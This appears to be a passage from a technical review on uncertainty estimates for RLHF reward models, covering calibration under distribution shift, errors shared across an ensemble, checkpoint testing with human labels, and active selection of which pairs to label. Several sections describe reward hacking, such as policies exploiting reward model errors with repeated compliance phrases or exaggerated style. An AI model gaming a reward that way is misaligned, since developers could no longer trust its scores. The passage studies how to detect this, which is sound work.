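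Heads, last-layer Laplace and dropout on a scalar head therefore take little enough compute to run on every output of a training run, though this holds for Laplace only while the backbone stays fixed or rarely changes. A fast judge that writes no reasoning can also run on every output if its fee is as low as JEV's. DPO dropout adds most of a pass, which is practical for moderately short responses. Full ensembles, LoRA ensembles, pairwise models on large groups of responses, and judges that reason are better run on only a sample of outputs. For instance, running eight LoRA members on 5% of outputs adds an average of 0.4 passes per output, or about 7% to the arithmetic of the run.

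## Testing the estimates on outputs unlike the training data

Small heads, Laplace approximations and dropout take little enough compute to run on every output, but they are useful only if their estimates are reliable on outputs unlike the training data. There is much less evidence about this than about their compute requirements. Most tests use fixed benchmarks, but a policy trained against the reward model produces outputs that differ from the training data in other ways than the benchmark responses do.

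### What a test should measure

An uncertainty estimate can fail on shifted data in several ways. It may not rise at all. It may rise by about the same amount everywhere, so the developer can see that the outputs have changed but not which scores are wrong. Or it may rank errors correctly but give confidence bounds that are too narrow. Comparing average uncertainty on old and new outputs shows whether it rises, and error-detection AUROC measures how well it ranks errors.

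For the bounds, *RewardUQ* puts an interval r ± βu around each reward, where u is the uncertainty estimate and β a multiplier that sets the width. The upper bound on the preference probability combines the highest plausible reward for one response with the lowest for the other:

σ((r + βu) − (r′ − βu′))

The lower bound subtracts βu from the first reward and adds it to the second. If the rewards are 2 and 1 and βu is 0.4 for both, the score difference lies between 0.2 and 1.8, and the preference probability between 0.55 and 0.86.

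The expected bound calibration error measures how far raters' preferences fall outside these bounds. The developer sorts the upper bounds into bins and compares each bin's average bound with the share of cases in which raters preferred the response. A bin adds to the error only if that share is higher than the average bound. Suppose there are two bins of equal size. In one, the bounds average 0.70 and raters preferred the response 60% of the time, so the bin adds nothing. In the other, the bounds average 0.90 and raters preferred the response 94% of the time, a violation of 0.04. The error is the average over the two bins, 0.02. Lower bounds give the same figure, because a lower bound on the probability that raters prefer one response also sets an upper bound on the probability that they prefer the other.

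A low bound-calibration error is easy to achieve, since bounds of 0 and 1 always contain the true preference probability. Averaging within bins can also hide failures. If half the pairs in a bin have a true preference probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.55, the average is 0.75, so an upper bound of 0.80 holds on average but fails for half the pairs. The measure therefore detects bounds that are much too narrow, but it can't show that the bounds hold for 95% of pairs.

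*RewardUQ* also calls a verdict confident when the two responses' reward intervals don't overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. Every model in the table judges 110 pairs and gets 100 right, so the models differ only in the width of their intervals. The counts for wide and medium intervals come from examples in the paper, and the bottom row adds a model with no uncertainty estimate.

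| Intervals | Confident, right | Unsure, right | Confident, wrong | Unsure, wrong | Confident-true rate | Confident-false rate | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 40 | 60 | 2 | 8 | 36.4% | 1.8% | 0.33 |
| Medium | 70 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 63.6% | 4.5% | 0.52 |
| Zero width | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.65 |

The last column is the score by which *RewardUQ* ranks methods. With T right verdicts and F wrong ones, of which CT and CF are confident, it is

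CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

For wide intervals this is 40/102 − 2/30, or 0.33. The model with no uncertainty estimate scores highest, even though all its mistakes are confident. The score therefore rises with accuracy and narrower intervals, as well as with better uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* partly guards against this by tuning only among settings with a bound-calibration error below 0.01 on validation data. But for intervals of zero width this error is half the ordinary calibration error, so a model with a calibration error below 0.02 would pass without any uncertainty estimate.

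### Four methods on RewardBench

*RewardUQ* tests an ensemble of 20 small MLP heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, dropout on a DPO policy with 20 masks, and a Bayesian linear head, which is the last-layer Laplace approximation without the p(1 − p) weights. The backbones are general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already trained on about 26 million comparisons. *RewardUQ* tests the LoRA ensemble and dropout only on backbones with up to 4 billion parameters.

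Each method was trained for one epoch on each of three datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork set (77,000), and the Tulu 3 set (273,000). Tuning used only UltraFeedback. The final test used RewardBench, with scores averaged over its four categories.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings but scored lower than the MLP heads after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method, especially for the two frozen-backbone methods. These did much better on Skywork backbones than on general-purpose ones, where they did worse than both dropout and the LoRA ensemble.

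Larger backbones brought diminishing returns. Accuracy mostly improved or levelled off with size, but the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. The paper attributes this to overconfidence in larger models. Calibration errors were mostly below 0.10. Bound-calibration errors were mostly below 0.04 but jumped for MLP heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, so a developer can't assume that bounds checked on a small backbone will hold on a large one.

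The Bayesian linear head's lead is hard to interpret. Its multiplier β was 0.5, compared with 2 for the MLP heads and dropout. The methods measure u on different scales, so these values don't show which method had narrower intervals, but the table above shows how much interval width can affect the score. A fairer comparison would choose each multiplier so that every method is confident about the same share of pairs. The finding about starting models is better supported, because the Skywork backbones also improved plain accuracy.

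RewardBench is also a mild test of distribution shift. A comparison of benchmarks in *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists the original RewardBench and RM-Bench as lacking unseen prompts, and the 26 million comparisons used to train the backbone may well have included similar material. *RewardUQ* doesn't test whether uncertainty was higher on RewardBench than on data like the training set. It also leaves out full ensembles, epinets and generative judges. It deliberately doesn't train a policy against any of the reward models, to keep the quality of the estimates separate from the many other things that affect policy training.

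### SNGP on two harder benchmarks

Xu and colleagues found that their SNGP model's uncertainty was higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on either the training or the validation part of HelpSteer2, the source of its training data. The gap remained when they compared pairs with similar score differences, so it wasn't only due to the benchmarks containing more pairs with close scores.

When Xu and colleagues sorted the benchmark pairs into ten groups by uncertainty, accuracy also tended to be lower in the more uncertain groups. The p-values are below 10⁻²⁹ on RewardBench and 10⁻¹³⁶ on RM-Bench, but they are this small mostly because the benchmarks contain so many pairs (2,985 and 11,943). If the tests used individual pairs, the p-values correspond to rank correlations of only about −0.2 between uncertainty and correctness, and to error-detection AUROCs of roughly 0.68 and 0.64. The estimate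 is informative but misses many errors. Its correlation with error is similar in size to what Gleave and Irving found for small ensembles, though they measured error differently.

Xu and colleagues' thresholds for sending pairs to a judge show how uncertainty compared across datasets. The last column covers pairs of responses that a policy generated while training against the reward model.

| Uncertainty above | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Policy's own responses |
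|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 24.1% | 26.7% | 6.6% |
| 1.30 | 42.5% | 44.1% | 9.0% |

The reward model was right on 87.3% of RewardBench pairs and 68.0% of RM-Bench pairs, so its error rate was two and a half times as high on RM-Bench. Yet the share of uncertain pairs was nearly the same on both benchmarks. Most of the extra errors came from pairs in which the wrong answer was more elaborate in style. The model's accuracy on those pairs was 44.9%, worse than guessing, compared with 87.2% on pairs where style favored the right answer. A developer who watched only average uncertainty would have concluded that the two benchmarks were about equally hard for the model.

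Estimated uncertainty was much lower on the policy's own responses than on either benchmark, so uncertainty on a benchmark is a poor guide to uncertainty during policy training. The difference may be because the run was short, with a single pass over 19,456 prompts, or because the prompts resembled the training data. Nobody labeled these responses, so the lower uncertainty doesn't show that the rewards were accurate.

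### How optimization differs from a benchmark

Benchmark builders choose responses without knowing how a particular reward model will score them, so the model overrates some and underrates others. Optimization favors overrated responses. Suppose 16 responses to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring response is overrated by 1.8 on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by 3.2. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a more general upper bound for ensembles. For K candidates, the bound is proportional to √(log K) and to the size of the error remaining in the ensemble's average score.

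Policy training also produces kinds of responses that the starting policy would almost never write. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an over-optimized policy repeats phrases about compliance and quality instead of answering the question. The learned reward model scored this response 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that unlimited comparisons from the starting policy wouldn't solve this problem. No reward model can represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the responses in the data. When the policy changes, so do the responses, and a different approximation becomes the best one.

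This matters for uncertainty estimates because more data does reduce the estimated uncertainty. In an invented example, quality depends only on length ℓ, in hundreds of words, and the true reward is 2ℓ − 0.5ℓ², which rises up to 200 words and then falls. The reward model is linear in ℓ and is trained only on responses under 100 words, so it learns a slope of about 1.5. After 60,000 comparisons, a Laplace approximation gives this slope a standard deviation of about 0.02.

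Now the policy generates one response of 400 words and another of 300. The reward model scores the longer one 1.5 points higher, a difference nearly 70 standard deviations from 0, but its true score is 1.5 points lower. An ensemble of linear models would give nearly the same wrong result, since they would all have learned almost the same slope. The uncertainty estimate correctly describes how well the data determine the slope, but it is calculated as if the relation between length and reward were a straight line.

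Ackermann and colleagues correct the reward model by retraining it on the old comparisons, weighting each one by how much more likely the current policy is than the starting policy to write its two responses. The method needs no new labels, and it improved policies for summarization and chat. A developer could in principle use the same weights with the old labels to estimate the reward model's error on new outputs. But if the current policy makes every token of two 400-token responses 1% more likely, the weight is 1.01⁸⁰⁰, or about 2,900. A few such comparisons would dominate the estimate, so the developer needs new labels after a large change in the policy.

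### Calibration as the policy trains

Zhai and colleagues found that uncertainty rose with stronger optimization, as did Zhang, Ton and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' uncertainty penalty grew as they selected the best response from larger sets. But an estimate that measured only distance from the starting policy would also pass such tests. A stricter test compares the reward model's probabilities with correct labels at successive points in training.

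Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) come closest to this in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. For their reward, they used a 26-billion-parameter decision model, the same kind of judge as JEV, to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. They calibrated it once, on 1,024 labeled solutions from four other models, and then froze it. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy against it for 100 steps and checked the policy's 25,600 sampled solutions against an answer key that was not used in the reward.

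The calibration error over the run was 0.074. In a separate run that used the same backbone's token probabilities as the reward, it was 0.141. The decision model's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy wasn't learning to collect undeserved reward. A constant gap of 0.05 would by itself produce a calibration error of 0.05, so much of the 0.074 may be a steady underestimate that is easy to correct.

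The calibration failed when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained on the 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly got wrong. The average predicted probability was 0.28, but only 17% of solutions were correct. The model still ranked correct solutions above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.89. At a cutoff of 0.5, it accepted 65% of correct solutions and 9% to 10% of wrong ones. Because wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones by about five to one, roughly 40% of the accepted solutions were wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labeled solutions to hard problems.

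These results support recalibrating when the mix of outputs changes, but they provide little evidence about human preferences. The task had an answer key, so raters couldn't disagree. The policy also changed only moderately, with accuracy on a standard test rising from 72.2% to 76.8%. The authors work for FuturixAI, which built the decision model. They note that earlier studies measured calibration on fixed benchmarks, if at all, and a comparable measurement for human preferences still seems to be missing.

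Conformal prediction doesn't remove the need for such measurements, because its standard guarantee, like that of Jung and colleagues, stops holding as the policy's outputs change. The method sets the width of the bounds from a model's errors on held-out data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses it to reduce the influence of unreliable rewards during training.

### Errors that every member shares

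Disagreement may be more informative when it is unusually high. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two eight-billion-parameter reward models on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, changing only the random seed. On ordinary responses, the correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05. They then trained a policy to write responses that one model scored high and the other low, and on these the correlation was −0.70.

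The second figure partly results from how disagreement was measured. The measure was the first model's score minus a multiple of the second's, and the first model's scores were similar in both sets of responses. High disagreement therefore mostly meant that the second model, which was trained on the gold model's labels, gave the response a low score. Still, the search found real weaknesses. Well-known reward models with up to 340 billion parameters gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. But a search for disagreement can't find a response that both models overrate.

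Afrin and Shihab prove that no use of the ensemble members' scores can reveal an error that every member shares. Suppose every member scores a response at 3. Its true quality may be 3, or it may be 1 with every member overrating it by 2. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two. The developer needs information from outside the ensemble, such as a human label or a test that checks the answer.

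How much members share can be expressed as an effective number of independent members. For J members whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

When Afrin and Shihab tested panels drawn from three model families, four members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of members would be equivalent to only 1.8. The spread between members also understates the error. If each member's error has a variance of 1, the variance between members is 0.44. A developer who assumed independent errors would divide this by four and expect the average score to have an error variance of 0.11, but it is actually 0.67, six times as large.

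The figure of 1.5 is rough because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned model. They prove that noise in such a reference looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel, so the true figure may be higher. Any mistakes that the reference shared with the panel would instead push the estimate up, making the true figure lower.

Using models from different families does not prevent a policy from exploiting errors they share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average verdict of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, one of them the policy itself. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose at first, then fell with further training while the average verdict kept improving.

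Reward models are especially likely to share a preference for elaborate style because it comes from the labels, like the preference for longer summaries described earlier. Many comparisons differ in style, so the data determine this preference precisely, and both Laplace and ensemble estimates assign it low uncertainty. More comparisons of the same kind lower that uncertainty further. The policy can exaggerate the style far beyond anything the raters saw, as in the length example. Generative judges can have the same weakness to a lesser degree. DeepSeek-R1, the judge that Xu and colleagues used, was right on 94.0% of RM-Bench pairs where style favored the right answer, but on only 78.9% where style favored the wrong one.

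### A test for each new checkpoint

An ensemble can't detect errors that all its members share, so a developer has to check the uncertainty estimate against fresh labels as the policy changes. The following procedure does this with a few hundred labels per checkpoint.

1. Before policy training, fix the reward model, the estimator and the cutoff for a confident verdict. Run steps 3 to 5 on held-out comparisons like the training data to get a baseline.
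2. At each new checkpoint, draw prompts at random and sample responses. Form half of the pairs from two new responses, and the other half from a new response and one by the starting policy.
3. Ask two raters to label each pair independently, without seeing the scores.
4. Sort the pairs into groups by uncertainty and plot the average error in each group, with a separate line for each checkpoint.
5. Collect the pairs on which the reward model was confident but both raters disagreed with it, and look for features they have in common.

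The sample has to be random because pairs chosen for high uncertainty would include no confident errors. The two kinds of pairs also expose different errors. For example, if the policy now writes everything in an elaborate style, an error in how the reward model scores that style largely cancels between two new responses but shows up when one response comes from the starting policy.

The second label makes it possible to measure the error in a preference probability without knowing the true one. Let p be the model's probability, p* the true share of raters who prefer the first response, and Y₁ and Y₂ the two labels, each 1 or 0. Then the average of

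(p − Y₁)(p − Y₂)

is exactly (p − p*)², because the noise in the two labels is independent and cancels. Afrin and Shihab use the same idea to remove the noise of two imperfect references. If the model says 0.9 and the true share is 0.6, the product averages 0.09, which is 0.3 squared. With one label, the squared error averages 0.33, most of it disagreement between raters.

For pairs like this one, the average squared error has a standard error of about 0.02 over a sample of 200 pairs, and about 0.045 over each of four groups of 50. Labeling each of the 200 pairs twice, at five minutes per label, takes 33 hours.

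The plot shows whether a given uncertainty still corresponds to the same size of error. If all the lines rise and lie close together, the estimate still works on the new outputs. If a later checkpoint's line is higher, the reward model is making larger errors at the same stated uncertainty, as it would if the policy had found a shared error. A flat line means that uncertainty no longer separates accurate scores from inaccurate ones. Pooling the checkpoints would hide these differences, because uncertainty and error can both rise during training even if they are unrelated within each checkpoint.

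Confident errors need separate attention because they may be too few to move an average. If the model gives a response a 0.95 probability of being preferred, and that probability is correct, both raters will contradict it on only one pair in 400. Three such cases among 100 confident pairs would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. If the cases share a feature, such as headings or length, the developer can test its effect by changing only that feature in the responses and scoring them again.

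Raters can make the same mistakes as the reward model, especially if the training labels came from similar people. A wrong response that scores well with both will pass the test. To guard against this, the developer can include some prompts with answers that a program can check, and give raters sources or extra time on a few of the others.

Between checkpoints, automatic signals can show when to run the test early. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement among verifiers, and outputs with unusually high rewards but weak independent support. Liu and colleagues list repetition, excessive length and exaggerated style as typical signs of reward hacking. Average response length is the easiest of these to track, but it can rise for good reasons. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's runs, solutions grew from 837 to about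 1,050 tokens whether the reward came from the decision model or the answer key.

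## Turning an estimate into a request for a human label

A developer can save labels by using an uncertainty estimate to decide whether to ask a person at all, which pair of responses to show, and whom to ask. Most published work is about choosing the pair. In the best-known results, every prompt gets a label, so the estimate isn't used to decide whether a label is needed.

### Whether to ask

Under the simplest acquisition rule, the developer requests a human label when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold and otherwise keeps the reward model's prediction. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses this rule for robot control. Its disagreement score is 0 when all members of an ensemble prefer the same option and 1 when they split evenly, and a person is shown the pair only if the score exceeds a fixed cutoff between 0 and 1.

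A developer can set the cutoff at a percentile of the uncertainty estimates, which fixes the number of labels in advance. Setting it at a fixed uncertainty value lets the number of labels rise when the outputs become more unusual, but makes the cost hard to predict, because the same value can flag very different shares of two sets of outputs. Another option is the procedure of Jung and colleagues, which finds a cutoff with a guaranteed rate of agreement with raters, as long as the kind of output doesn't change.

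Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that a threshold can save labels in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*. They trained an ensemble of heads on a shared backbone to check each step of a mathematical solution. They sent a solution for labeling if, at any step up to the first predicted mistake, the standard deviation across heads exceeded 0.005 or the average confidence fell below 0.95. With half the labels, this rule matched the accuracy of labeling the full pool of 100,000 solutions. It beat random selection with the same number of labels by 3.3 points.

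They chose these two cutoffs by comparing results on the test benchmark, which probably overstates the margin a little, although most of the other cutoffs they tried also beat random selection. Using both conditions worked better than using either alone. Low confidence was a poor reason to request a label in Gleave and Irving's summarization data, where raters often disagreed. But a step in a proof is either right or wrong, so low confidence about it mostly reflects epistemic uncertainty. The labels came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, not from people.

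### Which pair to ask about

If a policy generates 16 responses to a prompt, there are 120 pairs to choose from. A reward model with many heads scores each response once and can then compare all 120 pairs with almost no further computation. For a smaller example, suppose there are four responses and two heads.

| Response | Reward from head 1 | Reward from head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.6 |
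| B | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| C | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| D | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The **largest-variance rule**, also called infomax, picks the pair whose preference probability varies most across heads. For C and D, the two heads give 0.88 and 0.12, a variance of 0.145. For A and B, they give 0.60 and 0.40, a variance of 0.01. The rater therefore sees C and D, although both heads rank them below A and B. The rater's answer won't change which response is best for this prompt, but it may improve the reward model on other prompts.

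In **double Thompson sampling**, the developer draws a head at random and takes the response it scores highest, then does the same with a second draw. If both draws give the same response, the developer repeats the second. In the example, the rater sees A and B, the two responses that might be best. The rule uses only how each head ranks the responses, so the heads' arbitrary reward levels don't affect the choice.

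In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) object to choosing which pairs to label by the width of the uncertainty interval alone. Suppose one pair has an estimated score difference of 3 ± 2 and another has 0.3 ± 0.8. The first interval is wider, but it runs from 1 to 5, so the preferred response is already clear. The second runs from −0.5 to 1.1, so either response could be the preferred one. Zhao and Jun propose labeling the pair with the largest remaining uncertainty, which is the interval's half-width minus the absolute value of the estimated difference. This is −1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so they would label the second.

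Measuring the spread in preference probabilities partly achieves the same result. The first pair's interval becomes 0.73 to 0.99 and the second's becomes 0.38 to 0.75, so the second pair now has the wider interval.

Their theoretical example has d separate directions, all with a true weight of 1 except for one with a small weight ε. Labeling the widest interval first takes on the order of d/ε² labels to get every preference right, while their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 directions and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. This comparison assumes that every preference must be right, but a weight of 0.1 can correspond to a preference probability of only 0.525, and a reward model that gets such a pair wrong does little damage.

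Over 50 runs on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, the new rule produced more accurate reward models than random selection and four other methods. Each reward model was a linear head on a frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. When these models chose the best of eight responses, two larger reward models also scored the choices made under the new rule higher on average, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

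In the same comparison, choosing the pair with the smallest score difference lagged at first, when the estimated differences were unreliable, and caught up later. D-optimal design, which selects pairs unlike those already labeled, did well early and then stopped improving.

### Variety within a batch

Raters work in parallel, so a developer usually sends out a batch of pairs before any labels come back. If the batch is just the 50 most uncertain pairs, they can be so similar that all 50 labels provide nearly the same information.

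The last-layer Laplace approximation can avoid selecting duplicates, because updating H for a new pair doesn't require its label. The developer picks the most uncertain pair, updates H, recomputes the other uncertainties and picks again. Suppose H is the identity matrix, several candidate pairs have an embedding difference of (0, 2), and one has (1.8, 0). Their uncertainties are 2.0 and 1.8, so the two most uncertain pairs are duplicates. If the preference probability is 0.5, the first choice adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 to H in its direction. The uncertainty of its duplicates falls to 2/√2, or about 1.41, while that of the (1.8, 0) pair stays at 1.8, so the developer picks that pair next.

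D-optimal design works in much the same way. It favors the pair that most increases the determinant of H, and adding a comparison multiplies that determinant by

1 + p(1 − p)u²

An ensemble has no such formula, because its members would have to train on the label first. A developer can instead limit the number of pairs from each prompt or topic. Thompson sampling also adds some variety, because each choice uses a fresh random draw. Asghari et al. and Dwaracherla et al. largely avoid the problem by taking exactly one pair from each randomly chosen prompt.

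Choosing prompts at random can be wasteful, as Das and colleagues showed with their example of one unusual prompt among a thousand. Choosing them by uncertainty finds the unusual prompt sooner but makes duplicates more likely, so the correction matters more.

### Whom to ask

A label from someone who can't judge the pair provides very little information. On a question with a right answer and no prior reason to favor either response, a rater who is right 90% of the time supplies 0.53 bits, and one who is right 60% of the time supplies 0.03, so an answer from the first rater provides about 18 times as much information. Uncertain outputs are often difficult, so an acquisition rule may select the pairs on which ordinary raters do worst.

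*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a developer's account of building reward models with human and machine labels, reports that even trained annotators often couldn't say with confidence which response was better, and that they weren't experts in every kind of mathematics and code. The authors joined in the later stages of annotation. They also found that mixing pairs labeled according to opposite preferences led reward models to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format.

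Liu and colleagues describe a method that selects the conversation and the rater together by the D-optimal criterion. Looking for the most reliable rater makes sense for factual questions. For questions of taste, it is safer to assign raters at random from a representative group, because a reward model trained on the most consistent rater will learn that person's taste.

The best rater may also be a model. A strong generative judge will often be better than a general annotator at hard questions with definite answers. *CoAct* (2026) combines human and AI labels.

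### Savings with simulated raters

Dwaracherla and colleagues reported the first large reduction in the number of labels needed for language models. Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each prompt, an acquisition rule chose two, and a simulated rater picked the better one. The researchers updated the reward model after every 32 labels but did not train the policy. To test a reward model, they had it choose the best of 100 responses to each new prompt, and the simulated rater compared each choice with an ordinary response.

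Double Thompson sampling did best, matching the result of 30,000 randomly drawn pairs with about a tenth as many. Infomax did well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept refining its estimates of poor responses, like C and D in the example above.

Random pairs are a weak baseline in this test. They consist of typical responses, while the test depends on ranking the very best of 100, so any rule that shows raters high-scoring responses has an advantage. Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested Boltzmann exploration, which favors responses with high predicted rewards and ignores uncertainty. It was the best of the rules they tried that used a single reward estimate. Double Thompson sampling still beat it by a wide margin, which is a better measure of what uncertainty contributed than the margin over random pairs.

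They also followed one pair on which the simulator preferred the first response 57.5% of the time. Both reward models favored the wrong response at some point. The estimate recovered under double Thompson sampling but not under Boltzmann exploration. It recovered because the confidence interval still included the right answer, so double Thompson sampling kept collecting relevant labels.

Asghari and colleagues extended this work to a policy that trains while the labels arrive. They used a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 prompts, and compared these three procedures, among others:

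| Procedure | Source of responses | Pair shown to the rater | Pairs used to train the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting policy | Two random responses | Random pairs |
| Online RLHF | Current policy | Two random responses out of 16 | The rated pair, plus pairs of high- and low-scoring responses |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | The two of 16 with the largest variance | Same as online RLHF |

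Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000. Several changes together produced this tenfold reduction in labels. The second row differs from the first both in using fresh responses and in how the policy learns from each prompt. The online procedures also add a small positive constant to each training signal, because performance collapsed partway through training without it.

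The difference between the second and third rows shows the effect of uncertainty, because those two procedures differ only in the choice of pair and in the heads that make the choice possible. Asghari and colleagues plot a clear gap between the two curves but give a ratio only for the comparison with offline RLHF, so it would be wrong to attribute a tenfold saving to uncertainty estimates. They report that earlier studies of active exploration found two- to fivefold savings.

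They also project that a million labels would match a billion under offline RLHF, a gain of 1,000 times. This is an extrapolation. They fitted each procedure's win rate after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

and extended both curves. The experiments stopped at 200,000 labels, so the projection goes five times beyond the data for one procedure and 5,000 times for the other. It is also very sensitive to the exponents. If 20,000 labels match 200,000 and a million match a billion, b must be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.9, a million labels would match about 340 million, and the gain would be 340 times.

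This study also used a simulated rater, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. Its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with independent noise and none of the errors people make when they are tired or misread a response. The study used the same simulator to evaluate the final policies. This is reasonable for measuring how fast an algorithm learns a given set of preferences, but the preferences of real raters may be less regular and harder to learn.

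The selected pairs might also be less useful with human labels than with simulated ones. One prompt was a question about the main reason an article gave for a 1933 order on gold. In the pair with the largest variance, both responses gave the same reason, one with a bulleted explanation and the other with a quotation from the article. A human label on this pair would mostly record a preference about presentation.

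Every prompt received one label, so the study doesn't test whether uncertainty can identify prompts that need no label. Asghari and colleagues list prompt selection as future work.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger model

Xu and colleagues tested using uncertainty estimates to decide when to request another judgment, but they requested it from a model instead of a human. When their SNGP estimate for a pair exceeded a threshold, they replaced the reward model's judgment with one from DeepSeek-R1. As a control, they sent DeepSeek-R1 the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

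| Pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs to the judge achieved 86% of the improvement from sending all of them, compared with 36% for random routing. On the harder RM-Bench, with 44.1% of pairs sent, accuracy was 81.9% when routing by uncertainty, 77.1% when routing at random, and 88.1% for the judge alone. A larger share of the reward model's errors on RM-Bench were confident, so the threshold missed them.

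The judge takes longer on uncertain pairs, so comparing methods by number of calls slightly favors uncertainty-based routing over random routing. Uncertainty-based routing still does better when the two are compared by time. Sending the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs to the judge took 540 seconds and gave 90.6%, while sending a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

The benefit for a trained policy was smaller, and the differences could be noise. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 28.5% with about 17% of pairs sent to it at random, and 29.8% with the most uncertain 18% sent. On MT-Bench, random routing matched or slightly beat uncertainty routing at the smallest number of judge calls and did worse at larger numbers.

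These results show that the estimate finds errors better than chance. Random routing was the only alternative tested, so it's unclear whether the estimate also beats the plain score difference. Xu and colleagues also didn't train the reward model on the judge's verdicts. They suggest doing that in future work, along with sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators.

### When random choice does as well or better

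*ActiveUltraFeedback* compared acquisition rules on a larger and more varied set of responses. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models wrote a response, an ensemble of small heads estimated the rewards, and a rule chose two responses for a judge model to compare. These comparisons were used to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. Both started from the same eight-billion-parameter model, and the table shows how much each improved. Differences of less than 0.008 between policies or 0.02 between reward models could be noise.

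| How the pair was chosen | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of 30, as scored by the judge | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen3 model | +0.137 | +0.100 |

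Infomax and double Thompson sampling both produced worse policies than random choice, and double Thompson sampling also produced a worse reward model. The paper introduces two rules meant to select pairs with a large difference in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the best response under one random draw with the worst under another, so in the example above it would pair A or B with C or D. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest plausible probability that one response is preferred to the other. With either rule, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better policies than 60,000 randomly chosen ones.

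This seems to contradict Dwaracherla and colleagues' finding that double Thompson sampling worked best, but the two studies used the labels differently. Dwaracherla and colleagues needed a reward model that could rank the top few of 100 responses by one language model, and comparisons between strong responses teach it to do that. DPO learns from the contrast between a chosen and a rejected response, and two strong responses provide little contrast.

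It is unclear how much the uncertainty estimates contributed to the successful rules. Pairing the best and worst of the 30 responses by the judge's own scores did nearly as well without an uncertainty estimate, but it requires the judge to score all 30. The reward model may therefore have been useful mainly because it found large differences between responses without extra labels.

Infomax may also have failed for a technical reason. Asghari and colleagues measure the variance of the preference probability, where the arbitrary level of each head's rewards cancels out. *ActiveUltraFeedback* instead adds the spreads of the two raw rewards. If the heads' levels differ a lot, every pair looks about equally uncertain, and the rule ends up choosing the pair with the closest scores.

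In the last row of the table, always comparing the same two models gave the best DPO policy but by far the worst reward model, because the comparisons had too little variety. Random choice, which provides plenty of variety, produced fairly good reward models. It also worked well with two alternatives to DPO once there were enough comparisons.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent benefit from active selection over random choice. They trained four policies of up to seven billion parameters with DPO on fresh responses, using reward models or GPT-5 models as raters. Their acquisition rule chose the prompts on which the policy's responses had the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. The rule took about 20 times as long per round as random choice.

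Neither part of that rule measures epistemic uncertainty. A prompt can have high entropy because it allows many good answers. So the study is stronger evidence against a popular shortcut than against ensembles or Laplace estimates. The extra computing time also looks worse with model raters, which answer almost immediately, than it would if a person spent five minutes on each label.

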